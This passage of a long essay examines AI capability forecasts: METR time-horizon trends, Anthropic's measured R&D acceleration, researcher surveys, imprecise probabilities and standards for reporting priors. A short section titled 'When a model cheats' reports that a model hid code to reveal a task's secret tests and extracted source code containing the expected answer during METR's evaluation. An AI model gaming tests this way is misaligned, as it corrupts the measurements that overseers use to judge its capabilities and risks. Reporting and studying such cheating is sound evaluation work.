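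METR's note is a good example of disclosure. In it, METR reports the size of a mistake it had made, compares defensible alternatives, plots them for 20 models, combines some of the corrections and lists the effects it did not model. METR concluded that the results of reasonable choices generally stay inside the published confidence interval. However, that interval is very wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Two of METR's combined corrections give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the interval's lower end.

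METR's main omission is that it did not recompute the doubling time under the alternatives. Forecasters need the doubling time more than any single horizon. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by 1.5 moves a forecast by 0.6 of a doubling, or a little over two months at 4 months per doubling. An error that affects only the newest models changes the slope of the trend, so the forecast error grows with the length of the forecast. Cotra puts Opus 4.5's horizon at about 5 hours and the release of its successor, Opus 4.6, 2.5 months later. Those two models alone imply a doubling time of 2 months with the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 and nearly 5 months with the private-task figure. Two models are too few to fit a trend, but the comparison shows how sensitive the doubling time is to errors in the newest measurements.

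All the formula-based alternatives also keep the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for an AI, and considers this proxy and the selection of tasks the biggest sources of uncertainty.

A forecaster can test how much a doubling time depends on any one model by refitting the trend with each model left out in turn. If, for illustration, the refitted doubling times ranged from 6 to 8 months, eight doublings would take between 4.0 and 5.3 years, depending on which model was left out. The choice of period matters too. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, reports that METR originally estimated a doubling time of 7 months, with a note that progress since 2024 might be closer to 3–5 months. Only six data points supported the faster figure.

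### When a model cheats

By June 2026, a scoring decision mattered far more than the shape of the curve. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. Sometimes the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another case it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

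| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of at least 24. That is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at 4 months per doubling. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it is not a neutral choice.

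METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment is sensible, but a forecaster who then adds the model to the trend as a new data point partly counts the old trend twice. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said this review changed none of its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

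### How fast is Anthropic progressing?

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before relies on an index instead of time horizons. Anthropic maintains its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

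That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggested that the all-developer estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that adding recent unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR's overall judgment, that 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising, reflects this spread better than the confidence interval does.

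The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the unit. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, doubling the pace on the index doubles the number of doublings per year, which squares the annual growth factor. METR's original 7-month doubling time means the time horizon grows 3.3x a year. At 1.3 times that pace it grows 4.7x a year, at twice the pace 11x, and at three times the pace 35x. A moderate range of speeds on the index, from 1.3 to 3 times the original pace, therefore becomes a much wider range of annual growth in the time horizon.

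Outsiders can check only part of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published its highest-level conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss, but warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*,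 2026).

His argument may be right, but the redactions hinder a kind of test that forecasts need. A forecaster can rerun a model with 1.3x, 2x and 3x, but without the evidence, outsiders can't work out how probable each value is or fully retrace METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute does not. Both claims can be true if other inputs grew, and the redacted material might help settle the question.

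Rounding can hide a lot, as an episode from August shows. Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

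### Horizons on real work

Naam objects that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in practice. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at internal research tasks of different lengths. From these data he estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert index scores into METR horizons are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who relied on METR's trend.

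Part of the gap comes from the benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a program can mark, and part from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be 3x to 4x, or about two doublings. Naam also grants that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His case therefore depends on whether real-work horizons are also growing more slowly.

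*Research acceleration* reports that, from March to October 2026, OpenAI agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can fit METR's curve to these figures by placing each range of task lengths at its logarithmic midpoint.

| Fitted to OpenAI's two bands | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
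| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

From the same data, a forecaster who uses the 50% horizon sees growth close to METR's trend, while one who uses the 80% horizon sees the slow growth that Naam reports, because the fitted slope became shallower. This is a rough calculation from two bands, and the 80% figures depend heavily on the assumed curve because they lie well below the two-hour tasks where the data begin. With a shared slope, which predicted best in METR's own test, the two horizons would grow at the same rate.

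The measured success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A company that gave its agents more monitoring to do would report a higher success rate even if the AI had not improved.

METR has moved some way towards Naam's position. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,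 and its staff considered none of the designs useful. These results support Naam on the present level of ability, but they don't show how fast ability at such work is growing, which would take repeated measurements.

### Asking people instead

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing a curve, but the answers depend on how the question is asked. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. In terms of time, a task that takes an hour without AI now takes 5 minutes instead of 10. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

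OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, these answers mean that having the agents is equivalent to having 43% more compute (1/0.7) or 67% more staff (1/0.6). Both figures are far below 12x, though the companies, models and questions differ.

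Longer-range forecasts have the same weakness. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In that survey, published in September 2026, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042. When the question was when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is 56 years, although definitions and wording probably explain part of it. The gap is about three times the 19 years by which the first date moved between surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

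AI Impacts has also varied which number the respondent supplies. One version fixes a probability and asks for the year ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other fixes a year and asks for the probability. In earlier rounds, the second version produced later dates. If every respondent had one consistent set of beliefs, the median year for a 50% chance would also be the year to which the median respondent gives 50%. A gap between the medians of comparable groups therefore means that the wording changed what people reported. Means can differ between the two versions even when everyone's beliefs are consistent. Three people whose 50% dates are 2030, 2040 and 2100 have a median of 2040 and a mean of 2057.

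AI Impacts collected the survey's answers in December 2024, before most of the measurements in this section. Only 10% of the researchers it invited responded. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its sample from.

The effect of wording also weakens a safeguard for priors. An expert's stated percentiles keep their probabilities on every scale, but the wording of the question may affect which percentiles the expert states. A forecaster who asks for the doubling time that has a 10% chance of being an overestimate may get a different prior from one who asks for the chance that doubling takes more than 9 months. Asking both questions would show how firm the expert's belief is.

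## Should a forecaster publish one distribution or a range of them?

Suppose a government asks for the chance that the toy milestone arrives within 3 years. The three scales give 17%, 29% and 44%, and the forecaster has no evidence that favours one scale over the others. AI forecasters have mostly dealt with such doubts by publishing a single distribution that includes their own judgement. Some critics want a range of probabilities instead, and others think there are some forecasts that governments should not rely on at all.

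### One distribution, adjusted by judgement

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo each gave the model's output for their own inputs and an "all-things-considered" forecast that adjusts for things the model leaves out. The adjustment moved Lifland's median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid 2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made it mainly because the model might contain mistakes he did not know about, and because it assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, although a shortage of data could slow AI down.

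Kokotajlo moved every date a year later, which changed his median from 2029 to 2030. He also widened the distribution at both ends, with a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. His intuition was that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he mostly trusted the model instead. He said he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines and expected to revise his forecast within a few months.

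The argument for adjusting a model's output by judgment is that forecasters know things their models omit, and ignoring them would make the forecast worse. Lifland's record gives this some support. In April 2025 his model put the median for a superhuman coder at December 2028, but he published 2030 because he distrusted the model. His August 2026 median for full coding automation, a similar milestone, was January 2030. His December 2025 adjustment looks worse. It put the median at mid 2032, and his August median was 2.5 years earlier and closer to the unadjusted model. Both comparisons rely on his own later opinion, because the event has not happened.

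Kokotajlo and Lifland published the model's output beside their final forecasts, so readers can see how much their judgement added. Lifland's added about 1.5 years at the median and 23 years at the 90th percentile. Readers can't see how much of the 1.5 years came from possible mistakes and how much from data shortages, and they can't check Kokotajlo's private information. They also can't tell how much the model's output would have changed on other scales, because a single adjustment covers that doubt and all the others.

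A forecaster can also adjust a distribution on different scales. Kokotajlo's median was roughly four years away, so adding a year lengthened the wait by about a quarter. Lengthening every wait by a quarter would have given the same median, but it would have moved a date 20 years away by five years instead of one. Kokotajlo dealt with the late tail separately, by eye.

### The case for a range

In a forum discussion of the *AI 2027* forecasts, Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends imprecise probabilities, argued that forecasters should not state distributions more precise than their evidence justifies. If a modeller is deciding between 40 and 50 as the median of some input and can find no reason to prefer either, DiGiovanni would keep both values and everything between them. He would still drop values he has reason to reject. For example, he thinks AI is progressing too fast for 2060 to be a reasonable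 median for AGI.

This differs from asking for a wider distribution, because DiGiovanni objects to giving a single exact probability. The toy forecast that is flat in the doubling time has a wide 80% interval, from 2.6 to 7.4 years, but it still gives exactly 17% for arrival within 3 years.

Another commenter replied that this was an argument against holding probabilities about any unprecedented event, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. DiGiovanni answered that beliefs about AI should still be probabilistic, but that the range should widen as events become less like those on which forecasters have been tested. Forecasters' successes show that people can be precise up to a point in some domains, but it is unclear how far this carries over to AGI.

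One of the *AI 2027* forecasters agreed that nobody can pin down the inputs with high precision. He still thought the work valuable because it introduced a framework and showed the reasoning behind the forecasters' beliefs more openly than prose would. DiGiovanni replied that, if those beliefs ought to be imprecise, reporting "an imprecise (yet still quantitative) forecast" would be more open. The forecaster gave good reasons to build the model, but he could have published several medians from it.

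The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one answer, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. Someone who has watched a fair coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses should be 50% confident of heads on the next. Someone who knows nothing about another coin's bias may also say 50%, by symmetry, but with much less evidence behind the figure. Joyce would represent the first belief by 50% alone and the second by the whole range from 0 to 100%. The statistician Peter Walley likewise held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, and considered lack of evidence the most important source of imprecision.

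Defenders of single probabilities can answer that the weight of evidence behind a probability shows in how much it moves when new evidence arrives. One more toss hardly changes the first person's 50% but may change the second's a lot. A forecaster could report this by stating how far the headline figure would move after a plausible new measurement. But readers would still see only one figure, with no sign that another scale would have produced a different one.

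Jake Chandler's argument, also reported in the encyclopedia, applies to doubling times. Someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat equal intervals of it alike, and should also suspend judgement about its inverse. No single distribution can treat equal intervals of both alike, because a distribution that is flat in a quantity is not flat in its inverse, but the set of all distributions can. The encyclopedia's real-world example of a quantity and its inverse is the time ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls.

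The set of all distributions is useless for forecasting, however. In the toy model, it gives a chance of arrival within 3 years of anywhere from 0 to 100%. Measuring a 6-month doubling time does not narrow this, because the set still includes a prior that puts all its probability on a 4-month doubling time. A useful range needs a rule for which priors to include. Including the three main scales gives 17% to 44%, and adding the annual growth factor raises the top to 69%. The choice of what to include is still arbitrary, but it now determines the ends of a range instead of a single headline number, and readers can see what was included.

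### Acting on a range

A decision-maker can't act on 17% and 44% at once. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for making a decision from a set of priors.

- **Act on the worst case.** For each option, find the prior in the set that makes it look worst, and choose the option whose worst expected result is best.
- **Rule out only what no prior favours.** Keep every option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Theorists call these options *E-admissible*.

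Troffaes illustrates them with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and six bets, two of which both rules reject. Of the other four, one pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a fourth pays 2.35 for certain. The worst-case rule picks the certain 2.35, because the worst expected payoff of the third bet is 2.28 and those of the others are much lower. The second rule keeps the first three bets and rejects the certain one. The bet on tails is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, the bet on heads is best if it is above two-thirds, and the third bet is best in between. The two rules can therefore recommend entirely different options, and the worst-case rule can choose one that nobody who maximized expected payoff using a single probability would choose.

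With more evidence, the set of priors shrinks and the second rule leaves fewer options. The worst-case rule usually picks a single option even when nothing is known. That is convenient for an official, but a single option is not evidence that anyone knows much.

A policy might prevent a loss of 100 units if the toy milestone arrives within 3 years and do nothing otherwise. If the policy costs 35 units, it is worth adopting when the chance of arrival within 3 years is above 35%, and a higher cost would raise that threshold.

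| Policy worth adopting above | At 17% | At 29% | At 44% | Worst-case rule | Options some prior favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | adopt | adopt | adopt | adopt | adopt |
| 25% | reject | adopt | adopt | adopt | either |
| 35% | reject | reject | adopt | adopt | either |
| 50% | reject | reject | reject | reject | reject |

All three forecasters support the 15% policy, so an official considering it does not need to decide which of them is right. The case for the 35% policy depends entirely on the scale, since only a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over doublings per year supports it. The range therefore matters only for thresholds between 17% and 44%. For these, an expert's direct estimate of the chance that the doubling time is below 4.5 months would be especially useful, because it does not depend on the scale.

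The table covers only three scales. The class of priors with density ratios of up to 4, computed earlier, gave a range of 9% to 62%, which makes the 15% and 50% policies disputed too.

In this example, the worst-case rule amounts to acting as if the chance of early arrival were 44%, because the expected loss from doing nothing is greatest when early arrival is most likely. But the rule's advice depends on how the official counts losses. If the official counts only the policy's gain or loss compared with doing nothing, then doing nothing always scores zero. The 35-unit policy has an expected loss of 18 units if the chance is 17%, so the worst-case rule rejects it. Counting the full losses makes more sense for an official who has to live with the consequences of early arrival. Under any single probability, both ways of counting give the same decision.

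### Do ranges permit foolish bets?

The main objection to imprecise probabilities concerns decisions made in sequence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines someone who assigns a probability range of 10% to 80% to a claim, such as rain tomorrow. This person is offered two bets on the claim, one immediately after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming. The same problem arises with the toy range.

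- Bet A pays $35 if the milestone does not arrive within 3 years and costs $65 if it does.
- Bet B pays $75 if the milestone arrives within 3 years and costs $25 if it does not.

Anyone who takes both Bet A and Bet B gains $10 whatever happens. Bet A is attractive if the chance of arrival is below 35%, and Bet B if it is above 25%. A forecaster at 17% takes only A, one at 44% takes only B, and one at 29% takes both, so nobody with a single probability refuses both. For someone who uses the whole range from 17% to 44%, each bet is good under some priors and bad under others. If that makes each bet optional, the person may refuse both and pass up a certain $10. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

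A defender of ranges could require people to bet as if their probability were the midpoint, here 30.5%. But someone whose evidence doesn't justify a belief of exactly 30.5% has no better reason to bet at exactly those odds. The defender could instead say that refusing Bet A narrows the person's range, so that they then accept Bet B. Elga objects that the refusal is not evidence about the milestone, so narrowing the range because of it would be like becoming confident of rain because you put on a raincoat. A third reply is that refusing A commits the person to accepting B. Elga answers that someone who cares only about money faces the same choice over B whether or not A came first, so they can't be rationally required to accept B in one case but not the other.

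His own correction weakened the argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that the argument does not rule out the worst-case rule. Someone who follows that rule and looks ahead will see that refusing A leads to refusing B and gaining nothing. Accepting A leads to accepting B, because A alone could have an expected loss of $9, while A and B together guarantee $10. So the person accepts both.

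However, the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails, so it is worth 50 cents on average. Before the bet, someone offers to reveal whether the coin landed the same way up as a second coin, whose bias is unknown. After either answer, the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the worst case is a loss of $2 and the person would refuse the bet. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 50 cents not to be told.

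Other philosophers defend ranges more broadly. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss argues in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) that cases of choice over time are evidence for imprecise beliefs, because common intuitions about those cases are more complicated than the objection assumes.

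Forecasters have taken up the dispute too. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a 2026 forum post, takes its title from Elga's paper and agrees with him. One reply was that the person has four options: A, B, both or neither. "Both" beats "neither" in every case, so a person who looks ahead will never end up with neither. The post's author answered with objections drafted by a language model. After refusing A, they said, the person still faces B alone, and nothing in the range then requires accepting B. The four-option reply works for someone who can commit to a package in advance, as governments often can because they adopt budgets and programmes as wholes.

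The objection is weaker against publishing a range than against holding one as a belief. Elga says that the same evidence may permit several sharp probabilities. On his view, the forecasters at 17%, 29% and 44% could all be rational, and publishing their figures together would only record that. An official who reads the figures still has to choose how to use them in a decision.

A second objection is that publishing a range makes forecasters less accountable. A scoring rule gives forecasters points once the outcome is known, and it is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 29% scores 0.08 if the milestone does not arrive and 0.50 if it does. Mayo-Wilson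 and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem showing that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise forecasts, such as ranges of probabilities. Forecasters who publish a range can therefore hedge with less risk of a bad score. Scoring each published version separately avoids part of the problem. If the milestone does not arrive, the 17% version scores 0.03 and the 44% version scores 0.19. Over many inputs, such scores could show which scale tends to do best.

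### Keeping some numbers out of policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more radical case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026 with a new preface. They criticize estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways. Inductive estimates rest on similar past events, as when insurers predict accidents from the records of similar drivers. There are no similar events for extinction by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deductive estimates rest on a reliable theory, which exists for asteroid impacts but not for AI. That leaves subjective estimates,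 which may be only guesses, and readers tend to trust a guess more when it is given as a number.

They conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why in order to act legitimately, especially when the restriction hurts some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt people and companies who benefit from such models. An official cannot justify the ban with a 10% risk estimate without explaining where the number came from. They advise governments to prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

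Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is much narrower than their title suggests. They say quantitative forecasting is good in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They accept extinction forecasts as academic work and say they might help companies.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. This is a good argument when forecasts can soon be checked, but nobody can score an extinction forecast that comes true. Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful either.

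Arrival dates are an easier case than extinction, because forecasts of them rest on measured trends and events will settle many of them within a few years. But the parts of a forecast that the trends do not determine, including the scale, still need an explanation. A government that adopted the 15% policy could tell the public that the policy made sense on all three scales. If it adopted the 35% policy, it would have to explain why it had spread its uncertainty over doublings per year instead of months per doubling, and no measurement in the toy model would support that choice.

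## What would an honest report contain, and how close do published models come?

A government can't explain why it relied on one scale unless the forecaster disclosed which scale the model used. Statisticians and regulators already have standards for reporting priors, and AI forecasters could adopt most of them.

### What do existing standards require?

Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, recommends that Bayesian analysts explain and justify every prior and add a sensitivity analysis suited to it. If a prior is meant to be vague, so that the data determine the result, they should show that other vague priors give similar results. If it is based on earlier research, they should show the result under a vague prior or under several differently informed ones. If the analysis supports a decision, they should report whether the decision changes under other priors.

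Few articles meet ROBUST, an older seven-item checklist for Bayesian clinical studies that includes a sensitivity analysis. Kruschke cites a review that scored 17 articles on medical devices against ROBUST, in which 24% fully reported the prior and 18% reported a sensitivity analysis. In another review of 99 applied Bayesian analyses, 88% had no sensitivity analysis of the priors. Even among 11 articles that did well on ROBUST, six missed one item, usually the sensitivity analysis.

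The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), contains non-binding recommendations for companies that want to use Bayesian methods in drug trials. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, companies have to justify how they use earlier data and show that doing so will not bias the results. Andrea Saltelli, the critic of one-at-a-time tests, has proposed a broader review called sensitivity auditing, which also examines a model's hidden assumptions, its builders' interests, and whether they understated the uncertainty of its inputs.

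These standards would improve most AI forecasts, but a forecaster could follow Kruschke's list and still hide the effect of scale. If the toy forecaster widens the flat range for the doubling time from 3–12 months to 2–14 months, the chance of arrival within 3 years rises only from 17% to 21%. Both priors are vague and give similar results, but a prior that is flat in doublings per year gives 44%. The WAMBS checklist, in the version used for a Utrecht University (2023) summer school, has the same gap. One of its questions is whether the prior has a notable effect compared with "non-informative" priors, which assumes that people agree on what a non-informative prior is.

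Another item on Kruschke's list, the prior predictive check, comes closer to exposing the problem. The analyst simulates data from the prior and checks whether they fit what the analyst claims to know. For the toy model, the simulated data could be the number of doublings in one year. The prior that is flat in months gives an 11% chance of three or more, and the prior that is flat in the rate gives 33%. A forecaster who would not be surprised by three doublings in a year has a reason to reject the first prior.

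### Six requirements for an AI forecast

1. State the scale and source of every input's range. Readers can then see where evidence ends and judgment begins. Lifland and colleagues do this well for the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied about 2 months, and a correction for one unusually strong model raised this to about 3.5. Kokotajlo used 5, partly out of deference to other researchers. From this, a reader can work out that the corrected survey figure would have made his date about six months earlier.

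2. Rerun the influential inputs on at least two fair scales, and give both the median and the probability by a date for each. Changing the scale can barely move one of these numbers and greatly move the other. The forecaster can't rely on a single ranking to decide which inputs are influential, because the ranking can also change with the scale. It is safer to reweight the saved runs for each input in turn and report every input whose scale moves the probability by more than a stated amount, such as 5 percentage points.

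3. Add a bar to the tornado chart for each choice of scale and of functional form, such as exponential or superexponential growth. These choices have no 10th or 90th percentile, so an ordinary chart omits them. Some also need testing together with other inputs. Kokotajlo's exponential run of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which dated an Automated Coder to 2034, gave 2030 with a doubling time of about 4 months. He also doubted that he should have kept the required time horizon fixed, since the switch changed how he interpreted time horizons. A forecaster who changes the curve should therefore list the inputs that need new estimates.

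4. Give bounds for a named class of priors. Reruns cover only the scales that someone thought of. The class needs a name because it determines the width of the bounds. Two of the classes computed for the toy model, for example, gave 23% to 43% and 9% to 62% for the chance of arrival within 3 years.

5. Publish the code and the samples. The samples should include the value drawn for every input as well as the resulting date, so that readers who prefer another prior can reweight them without running the model. Published code also lets critics find mistakes, such as the interpolation bug in the *AI 2027* model. Kruschke adds that analysts should fix the random seed and check that the code runs on a different computer.

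6. Keep the model's output apart from the forecaster's judgment. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from full coding automation to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised it to 60%. A reader who saw only the 60% would think the model supported a fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead's August 2026 adjustment is even easier to check because he wrote it as a rule. He thought the model ignored the possibility that AI would speed up hardware production, so he gave each run a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs. Anyone with the samples could apply these rules or remove them.

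### A half-page report for the toy model

A report that meets all six requirements can be short when the model is small.

> **Forecast of the time to a milestone eight doublings away, if nobody deliberately slows development**
>
> The central forecast is 4.0 years, with a 29% chance of arrival within 3 years. That chance ranges from 17% to 69% depending on the scale used for the doubling time, and from 3% to 54% depending on whether doublings get harder or easier. The doubling time lies between 3 and 12 months, a range taken from METR's 2025 description of the trend as 1 to 4 doublings a year. The distance of eight doublings is an assumption. In the tornado chart, the bar for the doubling time runs from 2.3 to 7.0 years, the bar for its scale from 2.5 to 5.0, and the bar for the growth curve from 2.8 to 5.7. The bounds in the table cover every prior on the doubling time whose density, relative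 to the log-uniform prior, varies by at most a factor of 4. This class includes the priors that are flat in months and in doublings per year, but not the one that is flat in annual growth. The forecaster chose the scales and curves before the first run, and lengthened every wait by a quarter in the final version to allow for obstacles outside the model. The code, the random seed and 10,000 draws with their arrival times accompany the forecast.
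>
> | Version | Median | Chance within 3 years |
> |---|---|---|
> | Central: log-uniform doubling time, exponential growth | 4.0 years | 29% |
> | Flat in doubling time | 5.0 years | 17% |
> | Flat in doublings per year | 3.2 years | 44% |
> | Flat in annual growth factor | 2.5 years | 69% |
> | Central, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 2.8 years | 54% |
> | Central, but each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 5.7 years | 3% |
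> | Bounds for the class of priors defined above | 2.6 to 6.1 years | 9% to 62% |
> | Central, after the forecaster's judgment | 5.0 years | 13% |

The reader learns that the growth curve matters about as much as the scale, which was not visible from the original forecast of 4.0 years. The reader can also see why the bounds exclude one of the reruns. To include the prior that is flat in annual growth, the class would need a factor of 32 instead of 4, and its bounds would then be 1% to 93%.

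The report could still be badly wrong. If the milestone were 12 doublings away, the central forecast would be 6.0 years, and no row in the table covers that case. Cotra's forecast failed because of a fixed input of this kind. Stating sources helps because readers can see that the distance is an assumption and try another.

### How do the published models compare?

The table scores seven models against the list. "Not found" is weaker than "no", because an appendix or code repository may contain a test that the main write-up leaves out. The third and fourth columns distinguish a change of scale from a change in the model's structure, such as a different growth curve.

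| Model | Ranges, scales and sources stated | Same range on another scale | Another curve or structure | Bounds over a class of priors | Tools for readers | Judgment kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | partly | not found | partly | not found | spreadsheet | not found |
| Davidson, 2021 | partly | partly | partly | not found | not found | yes |
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | partly | not found | not found | not found | interactive site | not found |
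| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | yes | not found | yes | not found | equations | not found |
| *AI 2027* timelines model, 2025 | partly | not found | partly | not found | code | yes |
| AI Futures Model, 2025–26 | partly | partly | yes | not found | interactive site | yes |
| METR's eight-input model, 2026 | yes | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found |

The models do worst on the two columns that deal most directly with priors. No model gives bounds over a class of priors, and only two get any credit for a change of scale. Davidson's 2021 report gets it for the three ways of counting research effort, although those definitions change the model's structure as well as its scale. The AI Futures Model gets it for the November 2026 update, which extrapolated several different quantities. Neither spread probability evenly over the same range of an input on two different scales.

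Forecasters have done better at reporting their models' structure than their choice of scale, probably because they argue about structure openly. They disagree about whether time horizons grow superexponentially, but few have asked whether months are the right scale for uncertainty about a doubling time.

The AI Futures Project's interactive site tells readers who disagree with its guesses to change them, and a reader who does so learns more than from a static chart. But sliders don't replace a report of how the forecast depends on scale. They usually leave the developers' scales unchanged, and readers have to know which of many sliders to move. Someone who doesn't already suspect that the scale matters has no reason to look, and most people will quote the default result.

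A website can also change after someone has cited it. One economist recorded that he accessed the AI Futures Project's forecasts on 25 October 2026. On 10 November, Lifland and his co-authors published forecasts with much earlier dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. A dated report with its samples would let readers check the numbers the economist used.

### What happens to a headline number downstream?

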